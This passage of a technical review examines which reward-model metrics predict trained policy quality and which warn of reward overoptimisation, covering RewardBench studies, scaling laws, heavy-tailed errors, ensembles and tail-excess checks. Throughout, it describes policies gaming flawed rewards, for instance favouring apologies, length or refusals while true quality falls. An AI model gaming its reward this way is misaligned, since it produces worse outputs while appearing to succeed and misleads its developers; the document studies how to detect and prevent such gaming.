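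The researchers trained with DPO on a separate dataset for each of the nine reward models. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of the same 8,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring response became the chosen one. For the rejected response, the researchers picked a random rank for each prompt and used the same ranks for all nine reward models. This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so the experiment can't show whether the size of the margins matters.

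The policies' final ratings ranged from 1172 for the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to 1216 for the one trained with Athene-RM-70B, each uncertain by about 10 points. A 44-point difference means the better policy wins about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly lower than the model they started from (1178), but within the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues compared these ratings with 12 metrics. Five, including three that summarise best-of-K curves, used questions with checkable answers. The other seven used 16,038 pairs of responses that people had compared on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on the human comparisons was the best predictor, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.77 for its evaluations. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that the policy can exploit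 a weakness in any one area.

Another metric was how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 language models matched the ranking from human votes. It had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policies. A likely reason is that errors on individual pairs partly cancel out in such a ranking but not during DPO.

None of the seven metrics based on human comparisons directly measures margin size. Even the Brier score here concerned the ranking of language models. One metric based on checkable answers does use the spacing between scores. The researchers rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, then measured how well they separated right answers from wrong ones (the area under the ROC curve). Rescaling doesn't change the order of scores within a prompt, so it matters only if they pooled scores from different prompts. This metric correlated with policy quality even on benchmarks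 where the others didn't. Learning from larger margins can't explain the correlation, because DPO never received the margins when training the policies.

These correlations come from only nine reward models, so a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also examined at least 74 combinations of metric and subject, so chance could easily have inflated the highest correlation. Both the test and the outcome also reflect the tastes of Chatbot Arena users, including in style. When the researchers adjusted the policies' ratings for style, accuracy on human comparisons became slightly less predictive, while the metrics based on checkable answers remained as predictive as before.

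Frick and colleagues found that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policies. But they had deliberately chosen reward models with high RewardBench scores, and within such a narrow range, other differences between the models can easily outweigh the one that the benchmark measures. The correlation therefore doesn't show that training a reward model to do better on RewardBench would harm the policy.

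### The same reward models under best-of-n and PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest correlation, from a much larger set of 113 reward models. Each was used to pick the best of 16 responses on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The reward models' average results on these benchmarks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Of the six parts of RewardBench 2, the one on factual errors predicted these results best. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but too many of their responses were correct for the choice of reward model to make much difference.

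They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table groups the results by how well the reward model matched the policy.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage and training prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
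| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine well-matched reward models, the RewardBench 2 score made almost no difference to PPO results. Results levelled off at about 60, and the best came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's training runs, which may have hidden some differences, because a policy that improved and then deteriorated would have counted at its peak.

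The three reward models from a different lineage had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and the best results under best-of-16, but with PPO, the highest-scoring one raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. The lineages were still closely related, since these reward models came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which, like the policy, was fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. The original RewardBench was no better at detecting the mismatch. All five reward models in the last two rows scored higher on it than any of the nine well-matched ones.

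The correlation can even reverse depending on which reward models are included. The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result, calculated from the paper's figures, is 0.72 for all 17 reward models. Without the three deliberately poor ones, it is −0.72. Among the nine well-matched ones, it is −0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few cases. RewardBench 2 can identify a very poor reward model, but in this experiment it couldn't identify which of the reasonable ones was best for PPO.

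It is unclear why lineage matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, which may be part of the reason. A difference in the scale of the scores could also contribute, since it changes how much the KL penalty restrains the policy. The researchers repeated the mismatched runs with a penalty of 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and still saw the gap. That is equivalent to multiplying every score by about 1.5, so the test rules out only a small difference in scale as the cause.

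Lineage doesn't explain Frick and colleagues' results. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from a different family than their Llama policy, ranked third of nine. The one trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which shares the policy's base model, ranked sixth. Lineage probably matters less here than in PPO because their DPO training used the reward model only once, to label responses from the starting policy. In PPO, the reward model keeps scoring new responses as the policy changes.

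### Newer and more specialised tests

Later studies mostly test reward models on a particular kind of preference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark covering ten cultures in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, where the reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate response out of four. They then trained policies with GRPO, using 17 reward models. Accuracy on the benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results on cultural tasks (a correlation above 0.77), while a translated version of RewardBench explained less than 10%. This supports testing a reward model on the subjects the policy will be used for. It doesn't show much about margins, because GRPO rescales the scores for each prompt, which removes much of the information about their size.

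In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what reward models learn internally. They froze each reward model and trained a small classifier on the internal representation that the model normally turns into a score. The classifier predicted ratings of six qualities, such as harmlessness and correctness, and in the harder version it distinguished three levels of each. Across ten reward models used to train policies with PPO, the classifier's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate for every quality.

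Those ten reward models came from two base models, each trained on five different amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 examples. More data would tend to improve almost any metric, so the result doesn't show that the classifier test is better than ranking accuracy. Distinguishing "harmful" from "slightly harmful" requires information about degree, but the classifier reads the reward model's representation, not its score, so it could succeed even if the reward model gave both kinds of response nearly the same reward.

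*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models favour responses that meet a particular user's needs. Across six reward models and a small policy with 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.257 with best-of-16 results and 0.371 with PPO results. With six reward models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to be clearly distinguishable from zero, so these results are weak evidence for the paper's claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

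Much of the weakness in the correlations comes from one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward. It was by far the least accurate, at about 54%, yet it gave the second-best results with both methods. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. The paper reports narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these account only for the limited number of test questions. The main uncertainty here comes from the small number of reward models.

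Ma and colleagues emphasise a different measure, NDCG, on which their benchmark scores 0.918 for best-of-16 and 0.927 for PPO. NDCG gives most weight to the top of a ranking, and the benchmark identified the best reward model for both methods. However, the scale is misleading here because a random order of only six items would average about 0.70. The two older benchmarks in the comparison scored 0.66 to 0.70, so their rankings were no better than chance on this measure.

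PPO also gave erratic results in this experiment, which used no KL penalty. The starting policy averaged 0.136, and the six trained policies ranged from 0.077 to 0.333, two of them below the starting policy. One reward model raised the policy's score to 0.361 on lifestyle questions and lowered it to 0.022 on questions about society. The reward model's benchmark accuracy was 67% on lifestyle and 72% on society, so accuracy did not predict the difference.

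*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides another case where reward models with similar accuracy produced very different policies. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, used as generative reward models that write out a justification before choosing a response, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, such as 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3. Qwen3-8B kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but got much worse when trained with RRM-32B, even as its reward rose.

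Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the two reward models' reasons for each correct choice with a reference justification. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Counting only correct choices with sound reasons lowers their accuracies to 30.6% and 44.5%, which puts them in the right order. A reward model that prefers a sympathetic response because it contains a bulleted list will choose correctly in the test, but during training it can reward unsympathetic responses that contain lists. Two reward models are too few to establish a general rule, and the check doesn't work on reward models that output only a number, because it needs written reasons.

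Accuracy has the same limitation for reward models that score each step of a solution. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, more accurate models tend to guide a language model better, but the relationship is not close enough to rank them by accuracy. For example, Skywork-PRM-7B scored only moderately on the ProcessBench benchmark but came first in four of six practical tests.

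### Is there any evidence for measures of strength?

No published study appears to have tested whether a better score on ordinal MAE or Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) leads to a better trained policy. Afsharrad and colleagues do show that a reward model can learn to predict strength ratings, and Kaufmann and colleagues show that PDC detects errors in the size of margins.

The closest substitute for PDC is the Pearson correlation in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They calculated it separately for each prompt and then averaged the results, so it doesn't show whether the margins on one prompt are too large compared with those on another. Razin and colleagues' flattened reward model has this flaw, which made it train the policy slowly. It matches the gold reward except that its scores are shrunken on half of the prompts. Its Pearson correlation within each prompt is 1, but its PDC over pairs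 from all the prompts would be only about 0.5, assuming the gold margins follow a bell curve.

A higher PDC wouldn't always mean a better policy. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, deliberately scoring a mediocre response too low helped the policy find an excellent one. The useful test would be whether PDC and ranking accuracy together predict policy quality better than ranking accuracy alone.

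RewardBench 2 measures margins in its "Ties" questions, which have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. Suppose it scores "red" 5, "green" 4.6 and "brown" 1. The gap is 3.6 and the spread is 0.4, so it passes. If it scores "green" 1.2 instead, the order is still right, but the gap is 0.2 and the spread is 3.8, so it fails. During training, such a reward model would push the policy towards "red" much more strongly than away from wrong answers.

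The Ties score correlated less with best-of-16 results than most other parts of RewardBench 2 did. Malik and colleagues explain that none of the seven benchmarks tests the skill that Ties measures. PPO would test that skill better than best-of-n, because PPO responds to the size of the gaps between rewards.

Theory suggests that spacing matters. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, another 2025 survey, explains that the EPIC distance between a reward model and the true reward puts an upper limit on how much worse the resulting policy can be. STARC distances also provide a lower limit, and any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. A metric based only on order could not provide such limits, because it would give models A and B the same score. But these limits cover the worst case and may be far from what usually happens.

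A direct test of PDC would need reward models that rank responses with similar accuracy but space their scores differently, and a training method that responds to spacing, such as PPO. Wen and colleagues' design already includes a known gold reward, so researchers could use it to calculate PDC without collecting new labels. They would have to replace the flipped labels with changes that distort the margins between scores but preserve their order.

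### The results side by side

The table below lists the main correlations. They aren't directly comparable because the studies used different reward models and measured success differently. The first row for PPO in RewardBench 2 includes the deliberately poor reward models and the second leaves them out.

| Study | Metric | Optimiser | Gold standard | Reward models | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
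| Wen and colleagues | Ranking accuracy on RewardBench pairs | Best-of-1,280 | Another reward model | 10 | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Ranking accuracy on RewardBench pairs | PPO | Another reward model | 10 | 0.61 |
| Wen and colleagues | Pearson correlation within each prompt | Best-of-1,280 | Another reward model | 10 | 0.66 |
| Wen and colleagues | Pearson correlation within each prompt | PPO | Another reward model | 10 | 0.69 |
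| Wen and colleagues | ECE | Best-of-1,280 | Another reward model | 10 | 0.17 |
| Wen and colleagues | ECE | PPO | Another reward model | 10 | 0.06 |
| Frick and colleagues | Accuracy on human comparisons | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 9 | 0.77 |
| Frick and colleagues | Ranking of 20 language models | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 9 | About 0 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 113 | 0.87 |
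| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 score | PPO | Nine benchmarks | 17 | 0.72 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 score | PPO | Nine benchmarks | 14 | −0.72 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on cultural questions | GRPO | Cultural benchmarks | 17 | Above 0.77 |
| Huo and colleagues | Accuracy of a classifier on internal representations | PPO | Win rates for each quality | 10 | Above 0.8 |
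| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy on personal preferences | Best-of-16 | Language model judge | 6 | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy on personal preferences | PPO | Language model judge | 6 | 0.37 |

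## Which metrics warn that a policy will game the reward?

These correlations concern policy quality after a fixed amount of optimisation, so they don't show whether more optimisation would make the policy worse. In reward gaming, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Often the cause is a few responses that the reward model scores far too high. Like the dangerous medical advice in the best-of-n example, these responses barely affect ranking accuracy, but optimisation makes them common.

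### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of a policy's response pairs correctly, and its errors are independent Gaussian noise. Now suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase that raises its score above that of every normal response, although its true quality is three standard deviations below average. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so ranking accuracy falls from 75% to 74.85%. A benchmark of 2,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, which is far too large to detect the drop.

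The table shows the effect on best-of-n. True quality is in standard deviations above the policy's average.

| n | Chance of selecting an overscored response | True quality without the flaw | True quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 64 | 6% | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| 256 | 23% | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −1.05 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 2.56 | −2.91 |

With the flaw, true quality peaks at about n = 60 and falls below that of a random response at about n = 550. The reward model's score rises throughout.

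Best-of-n can select an overscored response even if it scores only slightly higher than a good one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. A good one (true value 0.9) scores 0.62 and a mediocre one (0.6) scores 0.48, and each appears 49% of the time. The worst one (0.4) scores 0.64 and appears 2% of the time. Scores and true values have a correlation of 0.88 over the outputs the model normally produces. But best-of-n selects the worst output whenever it is in the sample, because it scores 0.02 higher than the good one.

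*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simple, real flaw in a reward model, which had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

### Gold-reward curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern systematically. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. When they optimised a language model against each of these smaller models, using best-of-n or PPO, the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

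Two formulas fit the curves well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

gain in gold reward under best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about n = 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

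Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely did better than chance. Policy size mattered little, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning with PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. A developer therefore can't use the KL divergence at which best-of-n peaks as a limit for PPO. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at the same reward-model score, although PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

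### How hard can a developer optimise?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of training data. Aouad and colleagues have since derived one. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain is roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p × M)))

K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The formula contains two limits. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so even a policy that knew those perfectly could only give the best of them. A KL limit of K lets a policy do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses. In both cases, the gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses to pick from.

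This implies that K should be close to log(p × M). A lower limit prevents the policy from making full use of the comparisons, while a higher one lets it move further than the data supports, which leaves more room for gaming. If M is 10,000 and p is 1%, the recommended K is 4.6, which corresponds to best-of-270. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises K to 6.9 and n to about 2,700, but raises the upper bound on the gain by only 22%.

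To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward each could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak grew in line with √(log M), which explained 95–99% of its variation. For the smallest reward models, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

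These results support the claim that extra data brings slowly diminishing returns, but they don't test the recommended KL limit. Nobody knows p for a real language model, and best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of only 8.0, which is below log M for any dataset with more than about 3,000 comparisons. The experiments also used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates training with a KL penalty. Neither method changes a policy's weights. All the preferences came from a reward model, not from people.

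A policy may game the reward even when its KL divergence is very small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its training reward rose while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still 0.007. Training software often logs a per-token average, so the KL divergence over whole responses may have been much larger.

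### Why Gaussian noise doesn't explain the fall

Under the Gaussian model used earlier to predict best-of-n results, the gold reward rises with n for any ranking accuracy above 50%. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that something else caused their falling curves. They suspected that reward models fail on responses unlike their training data. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, for example, a reward model may keep raising the score after extra length has stopped helping.

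Wen and colleagues found both rising and falling curves among reward models of similar accuracy. The gold reward hardly fell as n increased when the gold model was trained without flipped labels, but it fell for nearly all the reward models under test when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped. Changing the gold model changes the standard as well as the errors, so this comparison doesn't isolate a difference between reward models.

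*Whether or Where?* explains how the distribution of errors could make the gold reward fall. Suppose half of a policy's responses are good (true value 1) and half are bad (true value 0), and the reward model adds a random error to each true value. The table gives the probability that a response with a given score is good, for three types of error, each with a scale of 1.

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
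|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

If a good response has a true quality of 1 and a bad one has 0, the good one needs an error of 9 to score 10, and the bad one needs an error of 10. With standard Gaussian errors, an error of 9 is thousands of times more likely than an error of 10, so a response that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With heavy-tailed errors, very large errors are not much rarer than slightly smaller ones, so a score of 100 is almost equally likely for either response and is almost no evidence of quality. As n grows, best-of-n with heavy-tailed errors selects responses with ever higher scores, but their true quality returns to the policy's average.

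Best-of-n can select responses whose true quality is below average if the reward model's errors vary more for bad responses than for good ones, even when all the errors are Gaussian. The highest scores then come mainly from bad responses. In one simulation where this happened, ranking accuracy was still 82.8%.

Such a failure can appear only at values of n too large to test in practice. In the simulations, true quality had started to fall by n = 512 when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at that point, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall.

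### Warnings available before training

A reward model has a wrong margin when it scores the worse of two responses higher. A wide wrong margin is an obvious warning sign, but the average wrong margin depends on the unit of the scores, as in the comparison of error severity by Afsharrad and colleagues. A narrow wrong margin can also be enough for gaming, like the margin of 0.02 in the example with three outputs. No study described here tests whether the average wrong margin predicts gaming.

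The largest wrong margins may be more useful. In the example with one bad response in a thousand, 2,000 random pairs of the policy's own responses would have a 98% chance of including an overscored response. If the flaw adds a lot to the score, the pair containing that response will have an unusually wide wrong margin. A benchmark built from other models' responses may never include the phrase that triggers the flaw.

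The Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs also depends on the size of wrong margins. A pair with a margin of 20 in the wrong direction has a loss of about 20, so if 0.2% of pairs have such a margin, they add about 0.04 to the average loss. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this when they compared held-out loss with gold reward at n = 1,000.

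**The best-of-n curve.** A developer can look for a decline in true quality as n grows before training the policy. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turned this curve into a single number. They tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems with up to 1,024 responses each, and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the results. Their degree of overoptimisation is

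area between the ideal curve and the reward model's curve / area under the ideal curve

The ideal curve shows the true quality reached by selecting with the gold reward. The measure is closer to policy regret, averaged over different amounts of optimisation, than its name suggests. A reward model that always achieves half the ideal gain has a degree of 0.5 even if quality never falls.

The measure explained more than 70% of the variation in results after PPO training. This is the strongest evidence here that a test done before training can predict how well a policy will perform. However, the result concerns final performance, and Kim and colleagues didn't separately test whether the measure identifies runs in which performance rose and then fell.

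Measuring the curve takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so the researchers looked for a test that needs less computation. They built 16 kinds of accuracy test and checked how much of the variation in the degree of overoptimisation each one explained. The table gives results for one of their two policies.

| Correct response | Wrong response | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before alignment training | 3% |
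| One rewritten step by step by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before alignment training | 18% |
| One rewritten step by step by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 21% |
| One rewritten step by step by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One rewritten step by step by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 94% |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 94% |

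The first row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics section. Its human solutions average 219 tokens, about half the length of the rewritten ones, so a reward model can tell the correct and wrong responses apart by length or style. In the last two rows, the reward model has to score every correct response above every wrong one. Accuracy can therefore predict well how a reward model behaves under best-of-n if the test includes many wrong answers from varied sources.

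Kim and colleagues warn against designing a test purely to match the degree of overoptimisation. One design explained about 90% of the variation in overoptimisation but 74% of the variation in PPO results, compared with over 83% of the PPO variation for another design. With only 14 reward models, however, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% figure runs from about 37% to 91%, so the difference between the two PPO figures could easily be chance.

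**Quality of the top-scoring responses.** *Whether or Where?* proposes a more direct check called tail excess, which is the average true quality of the highest-scoring responses minus the average for all responses. If it is negative, picking the highest-scoring responses gives worse responses on average than picking at random.

The paper applied this check to the responses in PPE, the best-of-K benchmark by Frick and colleagues, using the top 4 of 32 responses per question. Of 65 combinations of reward model and task, 6 had a negative tail excess, all of them in programming. One of the 6 involved Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, whose selections were 7.6 percentage points less likely to be correct at n = 32 than at n = 1. Eurus-RM-7B was the only clear case of a rise followed by a fall, with accuracy peaking at n = 2 and dropping 5.9 points by n = 32.

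The researchers then used half of each dataset to predict whether a lower limit on n would help on the other half. Tail excess scored 0.983 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and ordinary ranking accuracy on the same responses scored 0.972. This difference could be due to chance, and a lower limit helped in only 9 of 130 tests. The spread of the top scores, which requires no labels, scored 0.355, worse than guessing. Tail excess is still useful for choosing n because it applies to the range of scores that best-of-n selects from.

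Checking the top-scoring responses also requires fewer labels. In the example with one bad response in a thousand, a developer who generated 10,000 responses to a prompt would have about 10 overscored ones, all at the top of the list. Reading the top 20 would find them, while reading 20 at random would have only a 2% chance of finding even one.

**Accuracy on on-policy and adversarial responses.** The ranking accuracy result in *Whether or Where?* suggests that accuracy on the policy's own responses can be a good warning of gaming in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, Razin and colleagues found that reward models with low on-policy accuracy tended to cause gaming. They could measure this accuracy before training, but observed the gaming only afterward. The warning is incomplete, though, because the policy produces new responses as it trains.

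Developers can use adversarial tests to check how a reward model scores the kinds of new responses a policy might produce during training. For example, a developer might add an unnecessary apology to one of two identical answers and check whether its score rises. This can confirm a suspected flaw before training, but the policy may still learn to exploit a flaw that nobody thought to test. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, report that policies trained with more robust reward models wrote responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Excessive length is a common form of gaming, so these results are evidence that robustness helps.

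### Warnings that appear during training

**Disagreement within an ensemble.** An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data, changing only the random seed. If one has a flaw that the others lack, they will disagree about the responses that exploit it. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

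average score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose four of the five give a response 3 and the fifth gives it 8, while all five give another response 3.5. Averaging chooses the first response, 4 against 3.5. The other two methods choose the second, because the first response's lowest score is 3 and the penalty with λ = 0.5 reduces its combined score to 2.

During PPO on the ensemble's average score, disagreement between the reward models almost tripled. With 25% of the training labels flipped, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. With the disagreement penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The ensembles also reduced gaming. With flipped labels, best-of-n on the average score eventually lowered the gold reward, but using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty prevented any decline up to n = 12,500. Under PPO, those two methods needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a decline,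 while a single reward model needed one of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

The growth in disagreement was visible only during training. Coste and colleagues didn't test whether disagreement at the start of training predicts which reward models a policy will game. Agreement is weak evidence of safety, because reward models with the same base model and training data can share a flaw. If all five overrate apologies, for example, they will all give an apologetic response a high score.

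*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compared the policy's internal states on eight responses that gamed the reward and eight normal ones, and found clear differences. This might help a developer detect gaming early, but the comparison needs examples of gaming, which exist only after gaming has started. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) instead compares the distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold reward every 300 training steps. Average scores can hide a disagreement confined to the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most.

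In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer or refuse questions about images. A much larger model judged whether each response gamed the reward. The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained policy's responses that were judged to game the reward. The newly rewarded failure rate is that share among prompts where the trained policy earned a higher reward than the starting policy.

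Suppose the reward rose on 60 of 100 prompts, and the policy gamed it on 30 of those and on 10 of the rest. The reward hacking rate is 40% of all prompts and the newly rewarded failure rate is 50% of the 60 prompts, so gaming is more common where the reward rose. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several settings and concluded that training was creating new failures. The newly rewarded failure rate doesn't fully establish that, because it doesn't account for whether the starting policy already failed on the same prompts. Their direct comparisons with the starting policy are stronger evidence. With a reward that depended only on the form of the response and favoured refusals, the judge rated the 32-billion-parameter model's responses worse than the starting policy's in 54.9% of cases.

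Checking answers against a reference lowered the reward hacking rate at every model size, from 42.6% to 25.5% for the smallest model. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised it to 27.7%, because a response could pass by naming objects without using the image correctly. These rewards were fixed rules, so the rates may not carry over to reward models trained on human preferences. Both measures also require a trained policy and a judge more reliable than the reward. A developer with such a judge could apply it to the top-scoring responses before training.
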